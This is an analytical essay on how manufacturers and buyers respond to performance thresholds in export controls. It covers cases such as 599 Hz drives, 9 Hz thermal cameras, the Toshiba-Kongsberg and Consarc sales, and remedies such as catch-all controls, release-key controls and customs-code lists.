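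Carmakers respond to thresholds even when only a label is at stake. R&D World reports research by Sallee and the economist Joel Slemrod on US fuel-economy labels, which round to the nearest whole mile per gallon. If a car falls just short of rounding up, the manufacturer can get a better label with a tiny improvement, made by reducing the car's weight or recalibrating it.

No well-known study seems to measure bunching in export-controlled equipment, though a less prominent one may exist. Manufacturers confirm in their notices that they cap equipment and explain why, but the notices don't show what share of the market is affected. A researcher could investigate this by comparing the maximum frequencies in catalogues from before and after 2014, ideally with sales figures.

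In some respects, the effect of a limit would be easier to study in drives than in many other cases. Standard methods assume that people can place themselves exactly at a cut-off. *Causal Inference under Threshold Manipulation* considers this assumption too strong for shoppers, who may not know where the cut-off is, but a drive manufacturer knows the limit and can set the maximum frequency precisely. Clustering at 599 Hz is also easier to attribute to the limit than clustering at 600 Hz, which manufacturers might have chosen anyway because it is a round number. There is little engineering reason to choose 599.

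It is harder to find how far above the cut-off the capped products were originally. *Discretion at the Margin* searches for missing contracts only up to 1.25 times the cut-off, which would be 750 Hz for drives. Lenze's i700 came down from 1,999 Hz, so a search that narrow would miss it.

### Thermal cameras at 9 Hz

The 2004 compromise on thermal cameras produced a similar cluster at 9 pictures a second (9 Hz). According to slides from the US Department of Energy, cameras at or below this rate can go to most countries without a licence, and many manufacturers sell fast and slow versions of the same model. In a fact sheet for one such camera, the PathFindIR, the manufacturer FLIR places the 30 Hz version under entry 6A003, which may require US authorisation for every destination except Canada, and the 9 Hz version under the much less restrictive 6A993.

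Most owners of a 599 Hz drive will never notice the cap, but moving objects look jerky on a 9 Hz camera. In the model, the cap hurts a much larger share of camera customers, which makes it more attractive to sell both capped and uncapped cameras. Someone inspecting a building for heat loss can use a 9 Hz camera, while a driver who relies on a thermal camera at night would probably want a faster one.

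The United States has also eased licensing for the faster cameras. In 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the list-based licence requirement for exporting certain thermal cameras to 36 destinations and required exporters to report on the sales twice a year. It cited the cameras' growing availability worldwide. A manufacturer that sold only to those destinations would have had less reason to offer a 9 Hz version.

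Slow cameras can still need an export licence. Under US regulations (eCFR), an exporter needs one for a 9 Hz camera if it knows that the camera will go to a military user. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped this requirement for exports to some of the closest US allies.

### Does capping defeat the control?

One can argue that a capped machine defeats the purpose of the limit. The company designs a machine that can exceed the limit, then exports it without a licence because of a restriction it added itself. The customer is the same, but the government no longer sees a licence application. The reduction may also be trivial, since going from 600 to 599 Hz slows a motor by about 0.17 per cent.

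Objecting that 599 Hz is only 1 Hz below the limit amounts to objecting to where governments set the limit. A 600 Hz limit with a reasonable safety margin already allows for equipment that reaches 599 Hz, so if such equipment is dangerous, governments should choose a lower number. Any limit leaves some equipment just outside it, whether or not the manufacturer intended this.

How much performance the control has removed matters more. A design cut from 605 Hz to 599 Hz has barely changed, whereas Lenze's i700 lost 70 per cent of its maximum frequency. If the purpose of the entry is to keep drives of 600 Hz and above from being exported without a government's knowledge, Lenze's response achieved that for its standard product, with little effect on customers who never needed the higher speed.

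Capping can also give licensing officers better information, because a buyer's choice between capped and uncapped drives shows whether they want high frequencies. If every drive is uncapped, the government in the earlier example has to examine sales of 1,000 drives, nearly all to customers with no interest in high frequencies. If the company sells both versions, the government sees applications for only 20 drives, each from a buyer who has asked for more than 599 Hz and can be expected to explain why.

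This benefit depends on the cap actually limiting performance. If the standard product can deliver full performance, a buyer with something to hide can order it and never apply for a license. The capability would then be exported without the government knowing about the sale. An honest data sheet does not guarantee that the cap will hold, because the drive may meet its stated limit on the day of export and exceed it later.

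Capping also limits customers whom the control was never meant to affect. Lenze, a German manufacturer, applied its limit to all i700 drives supplied from mid-2015, so a factory in Germany received the same 599 Hz product as a customer abroad unless it ordered the special version. Domestic sales involved no export, but separate standard products for domestic and foreign customers would have added to the company's costs.

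The evidence from drives suggests that capping performance is usually what the control is meant to achieve. The 2012 revision directed governments to take software constraints into account, so the nuclear suppliers evidently expected those constraints to place some drives outside the entry. The argument is weaker where the withheld performance remains in the product and the limit is easy to undo, or where buyers can combine many capped units, as they can with computers. Both concerns arose again when chip companies began designing processors for the Chinese market to stay within US performance limits.

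## How have buyers obtained what the limits were meant to withhold?

A manufacturer that caps a drive at 599 Hz wants to sell it without a licence, and most of its customers do not need the higher speeds. Other buyers want the performance that a limit withholds, and would probably not get a licence if they described their plans honestly. These buyers and their suppliers have got around limits by adjusting one of four things.

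| What they adjust | How this gets around the limit | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| The specification on paper | The exporter describes a controlled machine as a less capable one. | No |
| The machine after delivery | The buyer receives a machine outside the entry and later raises its performance. | The first sale can be. Supplying the upgrade may need a licence. |
| The order | The buyer orders components or several smaller units instead of the controlled item. | Often, if every item is truly unlisted |
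| The buyer's process | The buyer changes its own production method so that unlisted equipment is good enough. | Usually |

A catch-all control can still apply to the sales marked as lawful. The computer clusters that weakened the MTOPS limit are an example of buyers adjusting what they order.

Without changing the specification, buyers can also lie about who will receive the equipment, or hide its destination by sending it through a third country, which is called transshipment. These methods work whatever the limit is. Many cases, including the most famous one, combine several methods.

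### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

In the early 1980s, CoCom's rules banned sales to the Soviet Union of machine tools with three or more independent axes. Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB, wanted much more capable machines to mill ship propellers. A smoother propeller makes less noise, and navies find submarines largely by listening for them.

*The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), a King's College London case study for exporters, describes the deals. Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with a Moscow office, took the Soviet request to Toshiba Machine, which was 50.8 per cent owned by Toshiba Corporation. The first deal, in April 1981, was for four milling machines, for $17.4 million in total. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes, could shape a propeller 30 feet across and could coordinate nine axes at once. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a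 Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied numerical controllers and software. In April 1983, Toshiba Machine added four five-axis machines for $10.7 million.

Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg both asked their governments for permission to export and got it. Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry that the nine-axis machines were a different model, with only two independent axes, for a civilian facility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its controller was for this simpler machine. The exporters passed off the later five-axis machines as drilling machines.

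The two false descriptions probably made each other more believable. The Japanese ministry reviewed only the machine and the Norwegian ministry only the controller, so neither licensed the complete system. An official who had seen the machine might have wondered why a two-axis model was so large, but the number of axes a machine can coordinate isn't obvious from the outside.

The Christian Science Monitor reported that the companies also downgraded the four large machines before shipping them. If so, the case involved an upgrade after delivery as well as false papers, since computer specialists later set up the controllers in Leningrad. The present nuclear entry for machine tools would make this harder, because a machine it covers stays controlled even when the controller is left out.

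There are two accounts of how the West found out about the sale, and both may be true. In one, an employee of Wako Koeki reported it to CoCom. In the other, the US Department of Defense noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and connected this with other evidence. In neither account did a licensing or customs officer spot the false specification.

The Japanese government was slow to accept the allegation. According to a press account kept by the Reagan Library, Japanese officials told American visitors in Tokyo that they had investigated thoroughly and that no such machines had gone to the Soviet Union. Within a month, the government declared the case closed. American officials then raised the case at CoCom's annual meeting in Paris on 28 January 1987. On 2 March, more than three years after the first machines arrived in Leningrad, Japan again said the charges were unfounded.

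Toshiba Corporation later commissioned an American law firm to investigate. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* describes the firm's 45-page report as a story of disguised machine tools, stifled whistle-blowers and burned records. The partner in charge told The Christian Science Monitor that Toshiba Machine had authorised the sales at its highest level. The parent company paid for the inquiry and had an interest in blaming the subsidiary. Investigators found it harder to establish what Kongsberg's management knew, and King's College London says the company's links to the Norwegian state made them reluctant to investigate closely.

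### Penalties

In May 1987, the Japanese ministry barred Toshiba Machine for a year from trading with the countries under CoCom's embargo. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* calls this the harshest administrative penalty available. A Japanese court convicted the company and two of its executives. The president of Toshiba Machine and two executives of the parent company resigned. C. Itoh, the large trading house that brokered the export, lost the right to sell machine tools to communist countries for three months.

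Norwegian authorities shut down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with failing to give correct information about the products and their use. Police arrested three Kongsberg executives, but the time limit for prosecuting two of them had run out, according to an article reprinted in Current News' *Technology Security* (1988), a collection of press reports that the US Air Force prepared for Pentagon staff.

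American politicians wanted further penalties. One member of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in public, and Congress banned the sale of Toshiba products in shops on US military bases, where the company earned about $27 million a year. The Reagan administration opposed wider sanctions. Paul Freedenberg, the acting under secretary of commerce, argued that Japan should punish violations of Japanese law, and that it might cooperate less if the United States punished them itself.

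The one-year ban cost Toshiba Machine an estimated $100 million or more in exports, compared with $28.1 million for the eight machines. If both kinds of sale had the same profit margin, and the ban were the only penalty, the deal would still have been worth the risk to a company that put its chance of being caught below

28.1 / 100 ≈ 28 per cent.

The convictions and the damage to Toshiba's reputation made the consequences much more serious. But a company that expects a ministry to accept its paperwork may think it is very unlikely to be caught.

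### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

US officials said at first that the machines had enabled the Soviet Union to make ultra-quiet propellers. An official text from September 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987) places them in "the Soviet program to quiet submarines". Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. Representative Duncan Hunter put the damage at $30 billion, the estimated cost of building American submarines that could deal with the quieter Soviet ones. The Defense Department classified its own figure.

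The dates do not fit the strongest version of this claim. Only two of the nine-axis machines were in place by December 1983, and the five-axis machines were all working by late 1984. But Defense News, in an article reprinted in Current News, reported that the first of four quieter classes of Soviet submarine had appeared in 1978. Two more classes, the Sierra and the Mike, were in the water in 1983, too early for propellers from the Toshiba machines. The machines could have made propellers for some of the later Victor III submarines and for the Akula class, whose first boats entered service in 1985.

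Much of this analysis comes from Hitori Kumagai, the former head of Wako Koeki's Moscow office, who had reported the sale to CoCom. Kumagai calculated that the machines could produce 48 propellers a year, at 20 days each. That is plausible for four machines, each making twelve propellers in 240 working days. At that rate, nearly half the Soviet submarine fleet should have had new propellers by the end of 1987. Citing American data, Kumagai said that only about ten submarines in the newest classes had become quieter since their launch.

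This is one person's calculation, and it assumes that the shipyard ran the machines at full capacity on submarine work. The Los Angeles Times noted that US authorities contradicted one another about whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale, and Defense News found no public evidence that the machines had made a difference. The machines seem more likely to have helped an existing programme. Kumagai thought the real danger was that they greatly shortened the time needed to make a propeller.

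If so, Soviet shipyards had already found a way to make at least some quieter propellers without the Toshiba machines, perhaps by accepting slower work. When a buyer has another process, a limit on machine tools can delay production and make each part more expensive, but it may not stop production. The harm from a breach is then the time and money it saves the buyer, which is much harder to estimate than the price of a new fleet.

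The case is also weak evidence against the limit itself. The exporters had to lie because a two-axis limit clearly covered nine-axis machines. The failure was in checking the number of axes stated on the application.

### Consarc's sale to the Soviet Union

In the same years, Consarc, an American maker of vacuum furnaces with a Scottish subsidiary, made a sale that did not require such a lie. The Soviet Union approached the subsidiary in 1982 about a plant for making carbon-carbon, a composite of carbon fibres in solid carbon that withstands extreme heat. It has several military uses, including the nose tips of nuclear warheads. A nose tip that wears evenly on re-entry keeps the warhead steadier, and the newspaper Newsday reported that this could make a warhead up to three times as accurate.

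The order included furnaces and industrial presses. Defense News reported that the British government approved the contract in 1983 and that CoCom's rules did not prohibit the exports. Alan Clark, a British trade minister, confirmed in a written answer to Parliament that the equipment was "not at the time subject to" CoCom controls and that British export licensing therefore did not control it either (Hansard, 1988).

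Britain changed its law in February 1985 to block exports of some of the equipment still needed to complete the contract, after officials concluded that the plant might make carbon-carbon for strategic uses. CoCom's other members later agreed to similar controls, but shipments of the most critical machinery had already begun in July 1984. British exporters could send a related product, carbon insulation for high-temperature equipment, anywhere without a licence until November 1986, according to another of Clark's answers in Hansard's *Fibrous Carbon Bonded Thermal Insulation*.

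Governments had known about the plant well before they acted. In December 1987, officials told a closed House subcommittee hearing that the White House and the secretaries of state and defense had heard of the transfer before July 1984. John Dingell, who chaired the committee, said that enforcement agencies had not been allowed to use their information until the shipments were largely complete. A committee staff member said the CIA had feared exposing its sources. The Customs Service and the Commerce Department agreed at the hearing that the sale was among the five most damaging transfers of Western technology to the Soviet bloc.

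The Consarc case is good evidence that buyers can get important equipment without breaking a list-based control, but it does not show that anyone adjusted a machine to a threshold. These accounts establish that the lists did not cover Consarc's equipment, but none gives a temperature, pressure or size that placed it just outside an entry. The reason could equally be that nobody had written a suitable entry. Clark also said only that the plant "might" serve strategic uses, and the hearing covered what the equipment could do, not what the Soviet plant went on to make.

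### Consarc's furnaces for Iraq

Consarc was in a similar dispute a few years later. Iraqi officials approached the company at a trade show and said they wanted furnaces for making artificial hips and knees and for materials research. In 1989, the US Commerce Department told Consarc it did not need an individual licence. The company's president, Raymond Roberts, said the equipment was consistent with the uses the Iraqis had described.

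In July 1990, a few weeks before Iraq invaded Kuwait, the White House stopped the sale of five furnaces to Iraq because they might be used to make metals for nuclear weapons. The furnaces were already in crates. JTA's *White House Fearing Intentions Blocks Sale of Furnaces to Iraq* quotes Roberts' account of the government's explanation: "it's not the nature of the equipment but the intentions of the end user".

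Sources disagree on whether the furnaces were controlled when the Commerce Department gave its advice. Roberts said the department had found no "strategic significance" in them. Wisconsin Project's *Testimony*, from a research group that campaigns for stricter export controls, calls the department's advice mistaken. It adds that on 1 July 1990 CoCom dropped controls on thirty categories of equipment, including skull furnaces like those in the Iraqi order, which melt metal inside a solid shell of the same metal. Officials who wanted to stop the furnaces that July could therefore no longer rely on the control list, so the White House had to intervene.

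CoCom relaxed its controls with the Soviet bloc in mind, not Iraq. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not agree on its own dual-use list until 1992. Until then, an item that CoCom released could lose its only multilateral control even if it was still useful for nuclear weapons.

Consarc later sued Iraq's industry ministry and a state bank for breach of contract and fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *N.J. Firm Seeks Fraud Judgment Against Iraq* reports that the company asked for $66.5 million and alleged that the Iraqis had misrepresented what the furnaces were for. Consarc won a default judgment, as Judge Sentelle records in a later appeal. A court gives a default judgment when the defendant fails to answer the claim, so this one is poor evidence of what Iraq planned and does not settle whether the furnaces needed a licence in 1989.

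### What is known about Iran and North Korea

Later cases involving Iran and North Korea include both listed and unlisted goods. In January 2016, a federal court in Massachusetts sentenced a Chinese businessman, Sihai Cheng, to nine years in prison for helping to supply Iran with American pressure transducers, which measure gas pressure and can be used in uranium enrichment. The transducers were on the control list. Cheng's associates exported them from the United States under licences obtained in the names of false customers in China, so they did not have to change the product or its data sheet.

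The UN panel that monitored sanctions on Iran before the 2015 nuclear agreement also reported attempts to buy goods just below the control limits. This is the most direct official evidence of buying below the limits, but the panel relied heavily on what governments chose to tell it, and its public reports contain too little information to calculate these goods' share of Iran's purchases.

Some of the best evidence on North Korea comes from first-stage parts of its Unha-3 rocket, which the South Korean navy recovered from the sea after the December 2012 launch. South Korea's defence ministry announced in January 2013 that it had found ten kinds of foreign-made component from five countries, and that the missile regime's rules covered none of them. UN experts who examined the debris also found ordinary commercial parts.

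These parts may have had little to do with thresholds. Some types of component are not on any control list, so a buyer does not need to find a version just below a limit. Selling them may still have been unlawful, because UN sanctions on North Korea cover more than the regimes' lists.

### How common is it?

False customers and transshipment appear more often in the public record than adjusted specifications do. For example, the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* reports that Norwegian police found a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices through other countries between 1974 and 1984. These indirect sales outnumbered the eight disguised Toshiba machines that became famous. The police also found that other European and Japanese companies had broken the rules for a decade.

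The record is a poor guide to how common each method is, however, because investigators don't have the same chance of detecting every kind of purchase. Suppose buyers make 100 purchases of controlled equipment through false customers and 300 purchases of sub-threshold equipment. These figures are invented. If investigators detect 10 per cent of the first kind and 1 per cent of the second, the public record will contain

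100 × 0.10 = 10 false-customer cases

300 × 0.01 = 3 sub-threshold cases.

False customers were a third as common, but a researcher who counted cases would conclude that they were more than three times as common.

A difference of that kind is likely. Buying through a false customer is a crime and leaves forged documents that a prosecutor can use, while a purchase below the threshold may break no law and so leave no licence application to check and nothing to take to court. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (US Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985), an overview of Soviet purchasing, describes a campaign to acquire technology both "illegally and legally", with thousands of pieces of equipment reaching Moscow each year.

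Enforcement also catches some honest exporters more easily than careful smugglers. By June 1985, Toshiba Machine's propeller mills were already in use in Leningrad. That month, Columbus Instruments, a small Ohio company, openly shipped laboratory equipment to a medical symposium in Moscow, including five personal computers worth $10,000 in all. The company's president had not thought the computers needed a licence, but US customs agents seized the equipment. The dispute cost the company several hundred thousand dollars, according to an article from The Nation in Current News.

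The number of known cases also depends on how hard governments look. US spending on export controls was due to rise to $39 million in 1989, more than five times the 1980 figure, so an increase in detected violations over those years would not prove that violations had become more common. Fewer cases may come to light when monitoring is cut back. Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel on North Korea in March 2024, and the panel stopped work the following month. A group of eleven governments has since taken over some of the monitoring outside the UN.

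Wreckage partly avoids this problem, because a component in a recovered rocket shows what the builder used, whether or not supplying it was illegal. On that evidence, unlisted goods matter more to weapons programmes than court cases suggest. But one rocket is a very small sample, and investigators can trace only the parts that survive with their markings. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much equipment buyers have obtained by staying below a limit.

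## What can regulators do about equipment just outside a limit?

Regulators can look at who is buying equipment that falls just below a limit, control whatever would raise its performance later, write broader control lists, or move the limit. Punishing offenders isn't enough, because a manufacturer whose equipment really is below the limit has broken no rule.

### Catch-all controls

A catch-all control applies to unlisted goods, so a company can't avoid it by adjusting a machine's specification. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted one in 2004, according to the group's own account of its history, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Under the group's Guideline 5, members should require a licence for unlisted items that "are or may be intended" for a nuclear explosive activity, which includes designing, making or testing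 a nuclear device or its components.

The group's rules for listed equipment are broader, because under them members should also refuse exports for use in certain nuclear plants that lack international safeguards, such as an uninspected enrichment plant. A government that copied guideline 5 word for word would therefore apply a narrower test to a 599 Hz drive than to a 600 Hz one.

The EU's catch-all, in Article 4 of its dual-use regulation, covers weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods that somebody exported illegally. What an exporter has to do depends on what it knows:

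- If the authorities have told the exporter that the goods are or may be intended for such a use, it needs a licence.
- If the exporter is aware of such a use from its own information, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.
- If the exporter only has grounds for suspecting such a use, it needs a licence if its own member state has adopted this stricter test.

Britain kept the duty to notify in its version of *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), an earlier EU law. US end-use rules depend on knowledge, and the regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. Officials can also infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids the facts, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking questions.

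The difference between knowing and suspecting matters because most warning signs are weak. Suppose a company receives 1,000 orders for unlisted equipment, and five are for a prohibited use. Three of those five and 50 of the harmless orders show a warning sign, such as a buyer that registered last month at an address it shares with other firms. These figures are invented. The chance that an order with a warning sign is for a prohibited use is

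3 / (3 + 50) ≈ 6 per cent.

A company whose order shows the warning sign isn't aware of a prohibited use, and a 6 per cent chance of one is not a high probability. The company should ask more questions, but if the answers are plausible, it can probably ship under a test based on knowledge. Under a test based on suspicion, if the warning sign counts as sufficient grounds, the company has to apply for 53 licences, 50 of them for harmless orders. Neither test catches the two prohibited orders that show no warning sign.

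EU countries use different tests. In the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), 16 of the 27 member states report that they apply the suspicion test, including Belgium, which applies it only in Flanders and Wallonia. Germany, France and the Netherlands do not. An Austrian company with grounds for suspicion therefore needs a licence for an unlisted machine, while a German competitor with the same order and the same grounds does not, unless the authorities have contacted it.

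The number of member states reporting that they use the suspicion test has risen quickly. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2022) lists only eight, including the Netherlands, which has since stopped using it. Some of the increase may be due to changes in reporting. Italy changed its answer on whether it uses the test from no to yes, but the decree it cites has been in force since February 2018.

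Governments also find it harder to coordinate refusals for unlisted goods. In 1992, the nuclear suppliers agreed to tell each other when they refused a licence for listed dual-use equipment, and not to approve the same transfer without first consulting the government that had refused it. Guideline 5 only encourages them to share information about catch-all refusals. A buyer refused in one country may therefore find a supplier in another whose officials have not heard about the refusal.

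Catch-all controls place little burden on most exporters, but they can be very disruptive for a few. Consarc's furnaces for Iraq were already in crates when the White House stopped the sale. In the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), "other/non-listed items" made up 8 per cent of the value of individual and general licences in 2024, or roughly €2.7 billion. This category includes more than unlisted goods, so the figure is at most an upper limit on licensed trade in them. Reported infringements of EU export controls rose from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024, while the number of staff stayed about the same. These totals also cover listed goods, so they are little help in judging how well the catch-all works.

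The main objection to a catch-all is that it depends on information the exporter usually doesn't have. An intelligence agency may have that information but be unwilling to reveal its sources, as the CIA reportedly was in Consarc's Soviet case. The European Commission (2026) is evaluating the whole dual-use regulation, and a public consultation on whether it remains fit for purpose was due to close on 15 October, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). A common suspicion test would remove one source of unevenness among the 27 countries, but companies would still have to guess at their customers' plans.

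### Software and keys that release performance

A buyer that seems harmless when it orders a capped machine may remove the cap later. The Nuclear Suppliers Group therefore controls some of the means of removing it. Item 3.D.2 on its list covers software and encryption keys specially designed to "enhance or release" the performance of an unlisted frequency changer so that it meets the listed values. These keys are codes that the product checks before it enables a function. Item 5.D.1 applies the same rule to high-speed cameras, which the group lists because they can record explosive tests.

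A manufacturer may therefore be able to export a drive capped at 599 Hz without a licence, but need one to send the same customer a key that lifts the cap. Items 3.D.3 and 5.D.2 cover software and keys that improve equipment already on the list. Without them, a company could get a licence for a modest drive and then make it much faster with an update, without a licence for the update. Manufacturers may still send bug fixes for equipment they exported legally, as long as the fixes do not improve its performance.

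These controls work with the note on considering "hardware and software constraints" when governments classify a drive. If officials think a cap is too easy to remove, they can classify the drive as a 600 Hz drive, and it will need an export licence. If they accept the cap, they can control the key instead. This gives manufacturers a reason to build caps that customers can't easily remove. But the group sets no test for how hard a cap must be to remove, so two governments could classify the same drive differently.

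A similar control applies to hardware for some cameras. A modular camera might fall below the limit of 225,000 frames a second until its owner adds a plug-in unit. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list includes plug-ins specially designed to bring such a camera up to the controlled performance, so a manufacturer can't avoid the controls by selling the camera and the plug-in separately.

Requiring a licence for a key that unlocks extra performance imposes little burden, because it mainly affects customers who want that performance. But a key can be short enough to send by email, where no customs officer will see it. Enforcement therefore depends almost entirely on the manufacturer, which has to protect its keys and record who receives them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also exempts software that is already in the public domain, since a licence requirement could hardly remove it from circulation.

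The group's July 2023 list has release controls for frequency changers and high-speed cameras, but not for most other equipment. The nearest equivalent for machine tools is a control on software that lets an electronic device coordinate five or more axes, whether the software is already installed or sent separately. Release controls also have no effect on a buyer who is content with the capped performance.

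### Components hidden in larger equipment

Exporters could also try to avoid a limit by building a controlled component into an unlisted machine or plant. Under the nuclear suppliers' principal-element note, the component can still be controlled, depending partly on its value.

As an example of the value test, suppose a listed pump costs €50,000. If the exporter bolts it to a €20,000 frame, the pump accounts for 71 per cent of the total and is almost certainly the principal element. Four such pumps in a €10 million coating plant account for only 2 per cent. Forty pumps in a plant at the same price would account for 20 per cent, and officials would have to consider whether the customer needed that many.

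The group gives no percentage at which a component becomes the principal element, which makes the note hard to apply consistently. But a fixed percentage would give exporters another limit to design around. An exporter who wanted to hide pumps could add enough cheap equipment to bring the pumps' share below the limit.

Under another note, exporting component parts should not defeat the controls either. This covers a buyer who orders a listed machine in pieces, but it is much less developed. Each government is to take "such action as it can", and the members are still looking for a common definition of component parts.

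The US Commerce Control List has a rule for firearms that requires less judgment than the principal-element note, because exporters don't have to weigh the value of each part. The Bureau of Industry and Security classifies a kit of firearm parts by the most restricted part in it, and treats a complete but disassembled firearm as a firearm. If governments applied this rule to industrial equipment, one listed valve could make a whole chemical plant subject to the valve's controls. The principal-element note avoids this by letting officials decide whether the valve is a principal element of the plant.

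Neither approach affects equipment whose components all fall below their limits. The notes stop exporters from using packaging to get around a threshold, but they don't restrict a machine designed to stay under it.

### Lists by customs code

The broadest remedy is to control equipment by its customs code instead of its performance. Customs authorities around the world use a shared system of numerical codes to describe goods, and an export declaration already includes one. A government can require a licence to export anything under a given code to a particular country, or ban those exports altogether.

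The United States and its allies use the Common High Priority List in this way for ordinary goods that Russia seeks for its weapons. The US government has a separate list of goods that could go into Iranian drones. Caves and Lincy (2025), in *Maximum Pressure on Iranian Arms Production*, write that many goods on the Iranian list fall below the thresholds on the main US control list, and that the list for Russia has a similar focus. They argue that these lists better reflect what such countries buy for military use. Both write for Iran Watch, a website of the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns for stricter controls.

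If regulators restrict equipment by customs code, a company can't avoid the restriction by slightly reducing a machine's performance. The international code for static converters, for example, covers both motor drives and telephone chargers, so a drive has the same code at 599 Hz as at 600 Hz. Customs officers also don't need a test report to tell whether a machine is covered. But the exporter declares the code and the destination, and can lie about both.

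Governments can also choose which codes to restrict based on what they find in weapons, rather than predicting what performance will matter. The European Commission reports that the EU expanded its restrictions on advanced technology for Russia during 2024 "in light of information from the battlefield". A coalition of 39 governments, including all the EU members, has adopted substantially similar controls. This approach suits weapons that use ordinary commercial parts, like those found in the North Korean rocket wreckage, but governments can respond only after the parts have been used.

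Evidence since 2022 suggests that diversion through other countries is the main problem. Caves and Lincy estimate that between half and three-quarters of Russia's weapon-related imports arrive through China and Hong Kong. Small trading companies often dissolve after the United States sanctions them, then reappear under new names.

In December 2023, a US executive order authorised sanctions on foreign banks that helped supply Russia with goods in 29 categories, which closely matched the existing lists. A bank that processed a front company's payment could lose access to the US dollar, even if the company itself was not under sanctions. In the first quarter of 2024, Turkish exports of high-priority goods to Russia reportedly fell by 40 per cent, and shipments through Hong Kong reportedly fell by 28 per cent over a similar period.

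Caves and Lincy attribute these falls to the threat to banks. The timing supports this, but the figures don't show how much equipment Russia lost, because other routes may have supplied more. Suppose Hong Kong had been supplying 50 units of goods, Turkey 10 and all other routes 40. Falls of 28 and 40 per cent would remove 14 units from Hong Kong's supply and 4 from Turkey's. If the other routes then supplied 12 more, Russia's total would be only 6 per cent lower. Caves and Lincy expect some of the effect to wear off as buyers find new routes, but think banks will keep checking goods more closely than before.

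If Russia still got the goods but paid twice as much, figures for volume alone would miss the cost the controls imposed. Caves and Lincy mention less efficient payment arrangements and barter, which probably raised costs, but they give no prices. Their figures are also better evidence for penalties on banks than for customs-code lists by themselves, because the falls came after the United States threatened the banks. The banks still needed a list of codes, since checking an invoice for a code is much easier than judging a machine tool's accuracy.

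The harm done by a code-based control depends on how much legitimate trade the destination has. A near-total ban may be tolerable for Russia or Iran, but Caves and Lincy say that refusing nearly all licences for such goods to China would be impractical and economically damaging. They propose stricter licensing for buyers with warning signs, such as a recent registration or a shared address, and easier treatment for established companies that have more to lose from sanctions. That would reduce the burden, but regulators would again have to judge buyers, and a smuggler could respond by using an older company.

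### Lower limits and added conditions

Regulators can lower a limit if dangerous equipment is passing just below it. In the earlier laser example, cutting the limit from 80 to 60 W caught 20 more military buyers a year, but only because nobody changed their orders.

Now suppose manufacturers respond to the lower limit by offering a 59 W laser. It is good enough for 100 of the 150 civil buyers and 10 of the 20 military buyers who used to order lasers between 60 and 80 W.

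| | 80 W limit | 60 W limit, orders unchanged | 60 W limit, with a 59 W laser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil buyers who need a licence | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| Military buyers who do not | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The lower limit gives manufacturers an incentive to offer 59 W lasers instead of 79 W ones. It still helps, because the ten military buyers who switched now have weaker lasers, but it achieves only half the expected reduction in unlicensed military sales. If the government then cuts the limit to 40 W, manufacturers can offer a 39 W laser. At some point the lasers become too weak for most customers, and manufacturers will apply for licences instead of reducing the power further, but by then the limit covers a large part of ordinary trade.

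A lower limit therefore makes most sense when there is evidence that equipment in the newly covered range is dangerous. Manufacturers would build to any limit that affected sales, so their building to the old one is poor evidence of danger. An EU country with better evidence can act alone by listing the equipment nationally. According to Global Sanctions, these national controls normally apply to exports to every destination outside the EU.

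Adding a condition can be more precise. If drafters join it to the others with "or", it can cover a machine whose manufacturer has reduced one kind of performance but kept another high. But every new measurement needs a definition and a test, and manufacturers can adjust their products to the new value too.

### Notification below the limit

The jump in legal treatment at a threshold is part of the problem, and governments can make it smaller by setting more than one limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security does this for shotguns. Those with barrels shorter than 18 inches are subject to national-security and regional-stability controls that do not apply to longer ones, and the crime-control rules change at 24 inches. A manufacturer that crosses one of these limits changes only some of its obligations.

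For industrial equipment, a government could require a licence above the limit and only a notification in a band just below it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group already uses a band for machine tools, but manufacturers have to reaffirm the accuracy of their models rather than report who bought them. The United States has required sales reports for some faster thermal cameras that it released from licensing.

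In the laser example, a government could keep the 80 W limit and ask exporters to report sales between 60 and 80 W. It would receive 170 notifications a year, 20 of them for military buyers. Most civil customers would get their lasers as quickly as before, and manufacturers would have little reason to design a 59 W model to avoid a short form. But a buyer with something to hide would have more reason to choose 59 W, so the reporting requirement would be less effective at identifying the buyers it was meant to find.

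Notification also does not block a sale by itself. If the exporter reports before shipping, officials can compare the buyer's name with other information and use the catch-all to require a licence. If it reports afterwards, they can only learn from the sale. In both cases, the reports are useful only if someone has time to read them.

### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | What it can catch | Who bears most of the burden | What officials need to know |
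|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-all control | Any unlisted item for a prohibited use | Exporters with doubtful orders | The buyer's real plans |
| Control on release software and keys | Upgrades after delivery | Customers who want more performance | How strong the cap is and who gets the key |
| Principal-element and component notes | Listed items in larger equipment or in pieces | Exporters of complex plants | What the shipment contains and what each part is worth |
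| Customs-code list | Whole types of goods, whatever their performance | Nearly everyone trading those goods with the destination | The true code and final destination |
| Lower limit or added condition | Equipment between the old and new limits | Civil buyers in that range | Where the danger begins |
| Notification band | Suspicious patterns of sales, if officials look for them | Exporters selling in the band | Which buyers are worth investigating |

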